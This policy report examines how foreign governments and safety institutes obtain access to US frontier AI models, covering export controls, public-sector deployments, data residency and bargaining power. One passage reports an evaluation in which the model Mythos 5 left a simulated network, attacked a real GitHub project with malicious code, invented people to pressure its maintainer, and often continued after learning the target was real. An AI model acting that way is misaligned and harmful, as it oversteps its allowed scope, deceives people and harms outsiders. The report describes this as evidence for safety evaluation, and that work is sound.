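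It is less clear that a foreign customer of a closed model receives an export, because only text leaves the developer's computers. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the provider does not ship "any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the department had supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to do so.

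A developer could argue that running a model for a customer is the same kind of service. The government could answer that a working method for breaking into a network is itself technology, even when it is delivered as text. No court is known to have ruled on the question. Litigation would have been of little use to ENISA because it would almost certainly have lasted longer than the ban.

The legal position changed again in November, when the department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule also removed a standing export control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control dated from January 2025 and was part of a wider rule that the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. Removing the control doesn't give foreign governments a right to any model. The US government can still try to restrict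 a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did in June, and a host state has no published list to check in advance.

### Control without an order

In July the White House took a larger part in choosing who gets new models, according to two people cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because an official can tell a company which customers worry him without formally approving or rejecting anything.

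The June directive barred the UK institute's foreign staff from using Mythos 5 without a licence, but by July they were running cyber evaluations on it. Much less is public about other countries' institutes. South Korea's agreement with Anthropic, which reportedly covers red-team evaluations, was announced on 17 June, when no Korean evaluator could lawfully use either of the company's two newest models without a licence.

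On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, which the US restrictions complicated further. The announcement came about 100 days after the offer, and the formal ban was in force for only 18 of those days. Foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved after the ban ended. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining delay came from ENISA's negotiations and how much from the US government.

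ENISA was already one version behind, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to American organisations. Anthropic also left the UK institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some British officials suspected Washington had asked for this.

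Two weeks later, a request by the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to delay British testing became public. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Even under this policy, the UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, possibly because the Americans had already finished testing it.

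The request seems to have worked about as well as an order. Anthropic had good reasons to cooperate, because the US Department of War had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

In October the administration reportedly reversed the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that this restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, British officials had needed Washington's agreement to test models from Google DeepMind, which has its main office in London. The evidence for the reversal comes from press reports, and the White House and the companies did not immediately comment on them.

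The table follows both approvals through the year.

| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's decision | Washington's position | ENISA | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to May | Supplies Mythos to about 40 partners | No known restriction | Negotiating | Tests the first version |
| 1 to 11 June | Offers ENISA access | Asks for voluntary review before release | Offer made, terms unsettled | No change reported |
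| 12 to 30 June | Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone; restores Mythos 5 to some US users on 26 June | Bars foreign nationals without a licence | No access | Barred from both models without a licence |
| July to August | Seeks to add foreign partners | Directive withdrawn; White House reportedly influences who gets access | Still waiting | Tests Mythos 5 |
| September | Limits Mythos 5.1 to US organisations | Asks developers to let US agencies test new models first | Tests Mythos 5, without access to 5.1 | No access to Mythos 5.1; tests GPT-6 Astra |
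| October to December | No public change for the EU | Reportedly drops its request about British testing | No access to 5.1 announced | Access reportedly restored; publishes tests of newer OpenAI models |

The US government had not published a general rule on foreign access by December. It finalised its framework for voluntary testing in August but kept it private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In December the administration met the companies that had signed its AI accord, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and set dates for hiring auditors and introducing internal controls. The White House statement, as summarised in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, does not mention foreign governments.

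### Why a contract is not enough

Suppose ENISA had signed a contract in early June that guaranteed it two years of access to Mythos. On 12 June, Anthropic would have had to break either the contract or US export law, which carries criminal penalties for wilful violations, and it would have broken the contract. A European court might have awarded ENISA damages, unless the contract excused Anthropic for obeying the law, but it could not have lifted the American order. The contract would not have bound the US government, which was not a party to it.

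Running the model in a European data centre would not have solved the problem. The directive applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, and an American company would still have controlled the model.

A developer can promise to resist an order to cut off a foreign government's access. After the US announced new tariffs in April 2025, RUSI notes, Microsoft published a set of European commitments that included going to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. Anthropic could make a similar promise, or agree to apply for a licence at once, warn ENISA as early as the law allows and keep an older model available. These terms would have some value, but they would commit the company only to try to preserve access, and ENISA would be without it during any court case.

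A host state that wants a firmer assurance has to ask the home state. It could request a licence that covers named agencies, similar to the licences foreign armies need for imported weapons. Or it could ask to join a "trusted partners" scheme like the one discussed at the G7 summit in June. The home state could still revoke a licence, but that would mean breaking its word to an ally, which could respond in other negotiations.

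Britain's experience in October suggests that lobbying Washington can work, but it is a separate task from negotiating with a developer. People who can explain a secure login system to Anthropic's engineers may not be able to persuade the White House. The Commission seems to have understood early that it had to do both. When it welcomed Anthropic's offer, its spokesperson said it was also intensifying its discussions with the United States.

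### The case for restriction

A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so each new user adds some risk. Someone can steal an account, an employee can misuse one, or the list of flaws the model finds can leak. According to Anthropic's account, cited by RUSI, a Chinese state-sponsored group already used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

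There is also an argument for letting the home state go first. If the US learns in August that a new model can break into a common type of server, it can fix its own servers before the model reaches anyone else. A 30-day wait might do an ally little harm. The wait would be harder to justify if the government never said when it would end, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

Tests can also go wrong, especially when evaluators switch safeguards off. During an evaluation in July, Mythos 5 failed to get the data it was seeking in a simulated network and attacked a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code and invented people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed. When Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point, the model started the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%,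 according to Kumari. If more evaluators ran such a model in more countries, there would be more chances for an accident.

But that episode also supports sharing models with allies. The UK institute investigated the attack with Anthropic and found that the model often continued even after being told that its target was a real person who wasn't involved in the test. American agencies have as much reason as British ones to want this information.

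The weakest part of the June directive was its use of nationality, which put a Russian intelligence officer and a vetted British evaluator under the same ban. Officials who believed they had found a dangerous flaw may have thought they only had time to write a blanket rule. That might justify a few days' pause, but it does not explain why the first partners readmitted were all American, when the UK institute had tested Anthropic's models safely enough for the company to keep inviting it back.

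Barring allies also does not prevent theft from the developer. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK institute, said AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a spy agency could steal Mythos from its developer without going through ENISA.

### The cost to allied defenders

Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis caused by AI, such as a global financial crash. Banks in Frankfurt and New York run much of the same software and depend on each other's payments, so an attack that begins in one city can harm the other. On this view, the US gains less from a lead over its allies than from a lead over a rival.

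Delay also shortens defenders' head start over attackers. ENISA could not test a version of Mythos until five months after the model's first release, and Chinese open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months. If that lag applied to Mythos, attackers might soon have been able to download a comparable model. But Mythos was unusually good at cyber tasks when it was released, so open-weight developers may have needed longer to match it.

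How much ENISA lost by waiting for access depends on who wrote the software at risk. When an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product, it normally sends the fix to all its customers, including those in Europe. ENISA's access matters more for software that Europeans wrote for their own use, such as a national tax system, which no American partner has a reason to examine.

Even then, somebody has to install the fixes. ENISA's survey for its 2026 assessment found that 45% of IT service management providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days, and ENISA expects AI to report flaws faster than many organisations can check and fix them. For a provider already three months behind, earlier access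 to Mythos would mainly have added to the backlog of fixes to install.

Even when patching is slow, the American head start can harm Europeans. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so if American operators have installed it and European ones have not, the Europeans become the easier targets. Washington could reduce that danger without giving ENISA the model. It could tell allied agencies before publication which fixes are most urgent, so they could warn the hospitals and banks that need them first.

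## What do training programmes and public-service deployments provide, and what do they cost the host?

Training programmes and public-service deployments provide accounts, lessons and sometimes local data storage, usually for a year or two. Some hosts pay for them and others get them free. Either way, the host gives the developer access to its schools or offices, and often a strong position when the accounts are due for renewal. Most published results count accounts or prompts. There is much less evidence on whether people learn more or work better.

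### What developers offer

When OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, it offered mainly to help partner countries build data centres (OpenAI, 2025). It also offered to supply a ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, and to raise start-up funds from local money and its own. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, the company's data-centre project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI said it would coordinate this work with the US government.

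The offer has since become broader and easier to accept. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) lists eleven national partnerships, some of which, such as those with Greece and Ireland, mention no data centre. Governments can also ask for help with schools, skills certificates, cyber security, disaster response and health. The school programme combines ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for education, with teacher training and research on learning. In Armenia, OpenAI is extending ChatGPT Edu and its programming tool, Codex, to 50,000 students, teachers and researchers.

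Anthropic has announced a national pilot for teachers in Iceland. It also has a programme in Rwanda and gave research credits in Australia. Google supplies Estonian teachers with premium Gemini accounts.

The developers' own figures mostly measure activity. OpenAI (2026) reports that 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan completed its AI-readiness training, and that 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. That is about 34 prompts per user, or one or two per working day. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten university educators in an early survey said they were more productive, and they estimated that they saved around five hours a week, though a timed comparison might give a different figure.

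OpenAI's announcements give no prices for school or government licences, so procurement records are more useful. Jisc, which provides technology services to British colleges and universities, valued a time-limited trial of ChatGPT Edu and related tools at $7.56 million, according to *OpenAI Sector AI Evaluation Pilot*, Stotles' copy of the official notice.

The table compares three deployments with more public detail.

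| | Estonia's schools | UK Ministry of Justice | Rwanda's teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | OpenAI and Google | OpenAI, through the reseller CDW | Anthropic and ALX, a training company that works across Africa |
| People | About 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers in the pilot year | 2,500 staff, with room to expand to 10,000 | Up to 2,000 teachers and some civil servants |
| Price | €4 million for the pilot year | £844,175 for the first year | Nothing for the state |
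| Who pays | The education ministry and private partners, half each | The ministry | Anthropic for the model, ALX for the training |
| Duration | School year 2025/26, since expanded | 12 months, extendable to 24 | A year of Claude after the course |
| Evaluation | Randomised trial, with OpenAI taking part | The ministry's own, still under way | A joint working group of the partners |

### Estonia's schools

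Estonia's AI Leap programme was a response to students' existing use of AI. *Margit Sutrop: vajame TI-hüppes ka hariduslikku tarkust* reports that in early 2024, 90% of upper secondary students had used AI for their studies, mostly through free commercial tools. In a survey that autumn, 47% of teachers said they had not used AI in their work.

The education ministry first looked for a European model and negotiated with the French company Mistral, but an official told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that Mistral's product was not ready. OpenAI and Google then had to sign agreements that forbid them to train models on student data and require them to store the programme's data in agreed data centres.

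Teachers got premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts from August 2025. Students had to wait until late January 2026, because schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until an amendment in December. These details come from Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study produced with AI assistance.

The students' app, which OpenAI built with researchers at the University of Tartu, runs on ChatGPT but behaves differently. If a student requests an essay on Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, and the programme tests the app against them and adjusts it when it falls short. This gives Estonia more practical influence over a product's behaviour than Australia gets from the clause on democratic values in its MOU with Anthropic.

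The pilot year's budget comes to about €160 for each student and teacher. Apolitical gives no breakdown between licences, training and research.

OpenAI reported higher teacher use of the programme than the Estonian figures show. In January 2026 OpenAI wrote that over 60% of teachers used ChatGPT Edu every week. Apolitical gives 1,456 weekly teacher users in December 2025, about 30% of the teachers in the programme and half of those who had activated an account. By March the number had risen to 3,523. This is slightly more than the number of teachers with active accounts, so it may count some people twice, once for ChatGPT and once for Gemini.

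In May OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Edu "reaches" over 20,000 students, roughly the number who were entitled to use it. *Ivo Visak: enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru* gives lower figures for actual use. Visak, who runs AI Leap, counts about 12,500 student accounts and between 4,000 and 5,700 monthly users in the spring. The app's average satisfaction score was 3.07 out of 5, and students complained most often that it asked too many questions instead of answering theirs.

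That complaint may mean the app is working as intended. Jaan Aru, who leads the impact study, argues in Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* that students learn better from step-by-step guidance but may not prefer it. Some use a different chatbot that gives the answer at once, so a well-designed tutor doesn't help them.

The University of Tartu is running the randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI, using students' chat logs and standardised tests. The trial is not fully independent because OpenAI supplies the product, but the company has promised to publish the findings, which were due later in 2026. By November the programme was already expanding across general and vocational schools, according to Eurydice, a European education information network. Euronews (2026) puts the two-year target at 48,000 students and 6,700 teachers.

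Smaller inquiries have found problems that do not appear in usage figures. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) describes interviews that a member of the programme's student scheme held with 22 students and 11 teachers in five schools. In some schools, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools are too few to show how common this problem is, but it means that national coverage did not give every student the same opportunity. In September the university's ethics centre published an analysis of 12 risks, from data protection to the future of the Estonian language. According to Sutrop, it concluded that the largest risks come from how schools use the technology and from political and educational choices.

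### The Ministry of Justice and ChatGPT

Britain's Ministry of Justice bought ChatGPT under an ordinary contract with a public price. Its *Order Form for Competed Goods and Services* sets the cost of 2,500 licences at £844,175 for the year from October 2025, or about £338 each. Expanding to 10,000 licences for the full two years would cost an estimated £6,753,400. That is exactly eight times the first-year price for four times as many licences over twice as long, so the estimate includes no volume discount. The ministry has redacted the detailed price schedule, which may include one.

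CDW won the contract in a competition among pre-approved suppliers. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, dates the award to 25 September, when the ministry was already using ChatGPT. The implementation plan in the order form reads "Pilot for winning solution in place" and states that no further work is necessary. A competing product would have needed installation and training, so the pilot gave ChatGPT an advantage before anyone compared prices.

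The ministry cannot give notice during the first year, and must give three months' notice after that. The form's entry for performance indicators is "Not used", and the published text does not tie payment to how much time ChatGPT saves.

OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) calls the pilot successful and claims time savings in writing, legal work and research, but gives no numbers. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, which covers the first year of its AI plan, describes evaluations of ChatGPT as ongoing and reports no results. It does report that Justice Transcribe, a tool that turns probation officers' meetings into notes, summarised more than 1.5 million meetings in just under a year.

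The ministry reserves ChatGPT for complex research, coding and specialist work, and gives all staff Microsoft's Copilot Chat for everyday drafting and summaries. Running two products takes more effort, but the ministry could move some work to Copilot if the price of ChatGPT rose.

The contract gives the ministry the right to audit the handling of personal data, as British law requires, and to inspect the processor's premises. However, the published text names CDW as the processor, and the ministry has redacted the terms it signed with OpenAI. CDW must impose substantially the same duties on any company that processes the data for it. Outsiders can't tell whether that rule covers OpenAI or whether the ministry could inspect OpenAI's own systems.

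### Rwanda's teachers

Rwanda pays no money for its programme with Anthropic and ALX under their late-2025 deal. The government contributes policy guidance, institutional support and access to schools, according to *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*, from Rwanda's Ministry of Education. Teachers take ALX's course on using AI at work, and those who finish it get a year's access to Claude.

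These free accounts may expire well before Rwanda's three-year MOU with Anthropic does. If each account cost $20 a month to renew, the price of the comparable ChatGPT Plus, 2,000 accounts would cost $480,000 a year. If Rwanda let them lapse, teachers would lose the tool they had been trained to use.

The education minister, Joseph Nsengimana, promised to judge the pilot by measurable improvements and to expand what works. The announcement's only usage figures come from ALX's learners across Africa, who held 4,000 chats with Chidi, a Claude-based tutor, in its first two days. These figures show that people tried the tutor, but not whether they learned anything. A working group of the government, ALX and Anthropic will draw lessons for national policy on AI in education. The two companies will know the pilot well but also have an interest in seeing it grow.

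Rwanda has another source of training, a programme run with MIT RAISE, a university initiative on AI education. It had reached over 5,000 teachers by the end of December 2025, according to MIT RAISE's *In Rwanda, First Round of National Day of AI Training Reaches 5000*, though this is the organisers' own figure. The programme aims to reach every primary and secondary teacher, and covers how to question AI and its role in society as well as how to use it. A country with such a programme does not need a developer's course for basic AI literacy, and can judge the developer's offer by what it adds.

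### Do people learn, and do the skills transfer?

OpenAI argues that people underuse the AI tools they already have. Its heaviest users consume seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the typical subscriber on the same plan, and 19% of active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for organisations, have never used data analysis. This is a fair argument for training, since giving people accounts evidently does not teach them to use the tools. But OpenAI is measuring how much computation people use, and more computation does not necessarily mean better work.

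Trial evidence suggests that a tool's effect on learning depends a lot on how it behaves. In a Turkish experiment, students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than a control group during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it, according to InternetUA's *Зробив домашку з ChatGPT, а тест провалив* (2026), which draws on an OECD report. A third group used a tutor that gave hints and did about as well in the exam as the control group. Estonia's app resembles that tutor, so it might avoid the harm without raising results.

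The same article describes a more favourable result from a Harvard experiment with 194 physics students. The median learning gain among students with a specially designed AI tutor was more than twice that of students in active-learning classes. Because both trials tested particular tools in particular courses, there is reason to wait for Estonia's own results.

*Frequent use of artificial intelligence may hinder students' academic performance* (Research in Estonia, 2025) describes a University of Tartu study of 231 students that linked frequent use to weaker results. The causation could run the other way, because struggling students have more reason to ask for help. There is better evidence that a short, structured programme can work. Human Progress reposted the evaluators' account of a six-week pilot in 2024, after which students chosen at random to take part did better on a paper test of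 English, AI knowledge and digital skills.

None of these studies trained people on one product and tested them on another, so they do not directly measure whether skills transfer between products. Some skills should carry over, such as checking an answer against a source, breaking a task into steps and knowing which records not to paste into a chatbot. Knowing how to build a custom assistant in ChatGPT is less likely to help someone who moves to Claude. A health ministry could test this cheaply by giving newly trained nurses the same tasks on both the product they trained on and a rival, then comparing the results.

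### How lock-in arises

A single user can easily switch to another chatbot, as the Estonian students do. Lock-in, a customer's costly dependence on a supplier, mostly develops when a whole organisation builds its work around one product.

If a health ministry accepts a free year of accounts for 10,000 nurses, the nurses will first form habits around the product, saving instructions that work and asking each other for help when something goes wrong. The ministry may then recognise a certificate in using it, similar to the "ChatGPT-based certifications" that OpenAI offers to educators and students. If the ministry required that certificate for promotion, changing supplier would devalue its staff's qualifications.

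Building a developer's model into government software ties the government more closely to that developer. The British government's Humphrey assistant and its Consult tool, which sorts responses to public consultations, use OpenAI's technology. Anyone who replaces the model in such a tool has to retest the whole tool, because the new model may make errors on forms that the old one handled well.

If each nurse needed four hours of retraining on a rival product when the free year ended, at £20 an hour, switching would cost £800,000, or £80 per nurse, before any work on software. The supplier could charge almost £80 more per nurse than its rival in the next year and still cost the ministry less that year. The ministry might be right to pay, since it has had a useful tool for a year, but it should include that cost when it decides whether to accept the free year.

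Estonia has limited its dependence in some ways. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the country gives teachers both ChatGPT and Gemini, and works with the Estonian Language Institute to improve how the models handle Estonian. Estonia could also use the 19 tutoring criteria to test another supplier's model. But the student app depends on OpenAI, and replacing its model would take more work than closing a teacher's account.

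Short agreements also help, because they give the customer regular chances to compare suppliers. The University of Tartu's *ChatGPT Education* describes an agreement that runs from December 2025 to December 2026, with licences mainly for employees. Customers would find it easier to switch suppliers if training used two products from the start and certificates tested general skills.

### Where data lies, and whose courts can demand it

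The Ministry of Justice was the first customer to get UK data residency, which OpenAI introduced on 24 October 2025. *Despite Risks, the UK’s Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT* (Kirkwood, 2025) quotes the government's promise that businesses could store data "on British soil".

If a probation officer pastes a case file into ChatGPT, the ministry needs to know where OpenAI stores the file, where the model processes it, and which governments can order OpenAI to hand it over. Data residency covers only storage. OpenAI did not promise in its announcement that the model would process the file in Britain.

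Who can demand the officer's file depends largely on who controls it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American communications or cloud provider that receives a valid legal demand has to produce data in its possession, custody or control, even if it stores the data abroad. Storing the file in a British data centre makes it easier for British courts to reach, but if OpenAI can retrieve it from there, an American prosecutor with a warrant may be able to obtain it in California.

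Under the Act, American officials need a warrant or another legal order to obtain the ministry's files. In limited circumstances, a provider can ask a court to set the demand aside because it conflicts with another country's law. Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice’s OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI* treats access under the Act as a risk, but ranks it below the risk that a foreign government could cut off the service. The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports that ranking.

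The ministry's contract allows for legal demands of this kind. The processor may depart from the ministry's instructions when "Law to which the Processor is subject" requires it, and must warn the ministry first unless that law forbids a warning. A separate framework agreement defines "Law", so the order form alone does not show whether that includes American law. Even if the definition excludes American law, the contract could not cancel an American order.

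If only the ministry holds the encryption keys, the provider cannot read the stored files. But an ordinary chatbot has to process readable text to answer a question, so the provider's systems still handle the contents.

Another approach is to have a local company run the service. OpenAI plans to supply German government agencies through the software company SAP and its cloud business Delos. If OpenAI's staff cannot access the agencies' data, a US demand to OpenAI for it would produce little. But SAP also does business in the US, so German officials would need to know whether it could receive a similar demand.

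### What to settle about model training

Estonia made it a condition that OpenAI and Google would not train on student data. Rwanda's announcement promises safeguards for privacy, but does not mention whether Anthropic may train on teachers' chats. Even a clear promise not to train can leave gaps, so a ministry should get written answers to these questions:

- **Which data is covered?** Besides prompts, staff produce uploaded files, answers and ratings. A nurse who clicks a thumbs-down button may send the whole conversation to the developer.
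- **What counts as training?** The developer might leave the main model alone but use the chats to improve a safety filter or another product.
- **What other analysis is allowed?** For its January 2026 report, OpenAI used automated systems to classify the content of ChatGPT messages, and published only aggregated, de-identified results. A ban on training would not necessarily prevent that.
- **Who can use the data for research?** Estonia's trial draws on students' chat logs, and OpenAI is one of the partners. The agreement should say who sees the logs, in what form, and how students or parents can refuse.
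- **What happens to older accounts?** The University of Tartu warns staff who already had ChatGPT accounts under their work addresses that the system will offer to transfer their data. The ministry should know whether its new protections cover those earlier chats.
- **Who can reuse local improvements?** If teachers and psychologists correct a model's Estonian or its tutoring, the developer may want to use their corrections elsewhere.
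- **When does the developer delete the data?** The answer should cover backups, subcontractors and records kept for safety investigations, as well as what happens if the developer changes its terms.
- **How can the ministry check?** Its audit right should cover the company that holds the data, not only the reseller.

The ministry should have the answers before it opens the accounts, because developers cannot reliably remove particular records from a trained model.

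## Which side has the bargaining power?

A host state can often bargain with a frontier developer on fairly even terms over models for ordinary office work, because several companies sell suitable models and the state could run an open-weight one itself. For the most capable models, the developer is in the stronger position, and its home state can overrule both sides. Hosting a data centre gives a state some bargaining power, but in Abu Dhabi it has also made the host more dependent on the United States.

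### What each side can withhold

Each side's power depends largely on its outside option, which is what it would get if the talks failed. A host government with a good substitute for the model can refuse poor terms, and so can a developer with plenty of other customers and sites.

| Held by | What it can withhold | Strong when | Weak when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Market access | The market is large and a law backs the threat | The host's own hospitals and firms rely on the model |
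| Host | Public contracts | Other governments are likely to copy the purchase | The contract is small beside the developer's other income |
| Host | Energy and land | The developer is short of power and few sites are ready | Other countries offer similar sites |
| Host | Data | Nobody else has it | The developer can buy or create a substitute |
| Host | Regulatory approval | The developer has already spent money on the project | Ministers have publicly promised that it will go ahead |
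| Developer | A scarce model | No rival's model can do the task | An open-weight model does it nearly as well |
| Developer | Computing capacity | The host has little of its own | The host can rent it elsewhere |
| Developer | Investment, by choosing another country | It has built nothing yet | It needs that particular market or site |

Public contracts give a host government less power than officials might expect, because they can be small compared with what developers raise from investors. The British Ministry of Justice agreed to pay less than £1 million for its first year of ChatGPT. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a preprint from the University of Surrey. A developer may still want a government customer as an advertisement to other governments. The host can use that by settling the terms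 before it lets the company announce the deal.

Foreign customers matter much more as a group than individually. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American developers earn a growing amount from users outside the US, so they would suffer if many countries shut them out. But few host countries have a large enough market to make that threat alone. The developers' side is far more concentrated. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries.

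### What Australian officials thought each side wanted

Governments rarely publish their negotiating aims, but Australia released part of a brief that officials wrote for ministers meeting Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 1 April 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed three aims under the heading "what we want": to encourage Anthropic to invest and operate in Australia in the national interest, to recognise the signing of the MOU, and to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Early access to models was not on the list. Safety appeared further down, as one of several areas in which ministers should promise to "turn intent into action".

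Officials wrote under "what they want" in their brief that Amodei wished to discuss his views on AI and opportunities to invest in Australia. The department withheld parts of the brief, so both sides may have had other aims. Judging by the published part, Australia was mainly trying to attract an investor, which helps to explain why the MOU is vague about testing.

Officials suggested that ministers offer Anthropic a "stable and secure operating context", along with renewable energy, land and skilled people. They believed the prospect of cheap renewable power was drawing Anthropic to Australia. But they noted that Anthropic was building its own data centres only in the US and bought space in other companies' buildings elsewhere. Anthropic could leave Australia without abandoning anything it had built there. Stability may have been Australia's strongest selling point, since attacks in March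 had damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

These papers also make Anthropic's main infrastructure promise, to align its operations with the government's expectations for data centres, look smaller. The department consulted the company while writing the expectations, and on 12 March officials promised to send it a draft. Anthropic therefore had a chance to influence the standard before agreeing to follow it. Consultation is normal and can prevent unworkable rules, and the released papers do not show whether Anthropic asked for changes. The company also promised to pay its share of energy and transmission costs in Australia, but this extended a promise it had already made in the US.

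Officials expected this "head agreement" to come first and the details later, so Australia gave Anthropic a meeting with the prime minister and a public signing before it had any specific commitment on testing. It could have asked for one in exchange, perhaps two weeks to test each new model. But Australia still had more valuable things to offer, because the MOU promises no contracts, grants or approvals. The brief also said the government was open to arrangements with other leading AI companies, and three weeks later it signed with Microsoft.

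The brief also covered copyright, which was the developers' main obstacle to training models in Australia. The Attorney-General was still considering the issue. But these rights belong to writers and musicians, so a government could not fairly trade them for a testing agreement.

### A worked example

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two parties will divide the gain from a deal. A simple version shows how much outside options matter. All the numbers here are invented.

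Suppose a deal is worth 100 to a host and 40 to a developer, before either makes any concession. Without the deal, the host would use a substitute worth 70 and the developer would serve another customer worth 30. Together they would have 140 with the deal and 100 without it, so the deal creates a surplus of 40. If they split that equally, each gets 20 more than its outside option. The host ends with 90 and the developer with 50, so the host concedes 10, perhaps through a higher price or a looser audit clause.

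The table shows how the result changes in two other cases.

| Case | Deal's value to host | Host's outside option | Surplus | Host ends with | Developer ends with | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitute | 100 | 70 | 40 | 90 | 50 | Host, 10 |
| No substitute | 100 | 20 | 90 | 65 | 75 | Host, 35 |
| Good substitute, 30% risk of a cut-off | 70 | 70 | 10 | 75 | 35 | Developer, 5 |

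When the host has no good substitute, it concedes 35 instead of 10, although the model is just as useful as before. The concession is half of what remains after subtracting the developer's gain over its outside option from the host's gain over its own. In the first case, the host gains 30 and the developer gains 10, so the host concedes 10.

The last case adds a 30% chance that the home state will cut off the service and leave the host with nothing. The expected value of the deal to the host falls to 70, no better than its substitute, so the developer has to concede 5 to get an agreement. Even with that concession, the host and the developer are each 15 worse off than in the first case. American developers therefore have a commercial reason to press Washington for predictable rules.

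A host can recover most of its loss by keeping the substitute ready. If it could switch at once during a cut-off, the deal would be worth 91 to it (70% of 100 plus 30% of 70). It would concede 5.5 and end with 85.5. In this example, keeping the substitute ready is worth 10.5 to the host, minus the cost of maintaining it.

These results assume that both sides know all the values, care only about averages, bargain equally well and keep their word. They also assume that one side gains as much from a concession as the other loses, and that the developer loses nothing in a cut-off. If the developer also lost its 40 whenever the home state intervened, the deal would be worth only 28 to it on average. The two sides would then get 98 in total from a deal, less than the 100 they could get separately, so they would not make one.

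Real negotiations are more complicated than this example. A health ministry that has to replace a failing system by April may accept terms that it would have refused in January. A developer may refuse Australia an audit right that it could easily grant, because Britain and Japan would then ask for the same. Agencies within the host government also usually have different priorities, and its energy minister may want the data centre more than its AI safety institute wants early access. The example cannot predict an actual price, but it shows why a host should work on its alternatives before the talks start.

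### OpenAI's data centre in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates had much more to offer than Australia. In May 2025 it agreed with the US government on a one-gigawatt data centre, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) summarises the agreement, which requires the site to meet American security standards. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the company's part, a one-gigawatt cluster with the Emirati company G42, three American companies and Japan's SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

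The UAE paid for this partly by investing in the US. OpenAI announced Emirati investment in its American data centres. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* reports that the UAE also promised to match any investment in new data centres in the region with an equal investment in the US. The UAE also accepted limits on its cooperation with China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

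In return, the UAE wanted advanced American chips. The US approved exports in November 2025 on condition that the UAE give security assurances and set up a controlled environment for the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official as first AI chips delivered* (2026). The first batch arrived in May 2026, a year after the agreement.

A US rule in July then allowed some buyers in the UAE to get advanced chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Emirati government agencies qualify with no end date, as do eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google but not Anthropic. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 qualify only until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list.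 The rule does not define what becoming an American company involves, and June Park, a political economist, expects them to try to keep their status without restructuring, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

The US could tighten these terms quickly. Export rules of this kind can take effect without the usual public comment or delay, and this one applied four days before its official publication.

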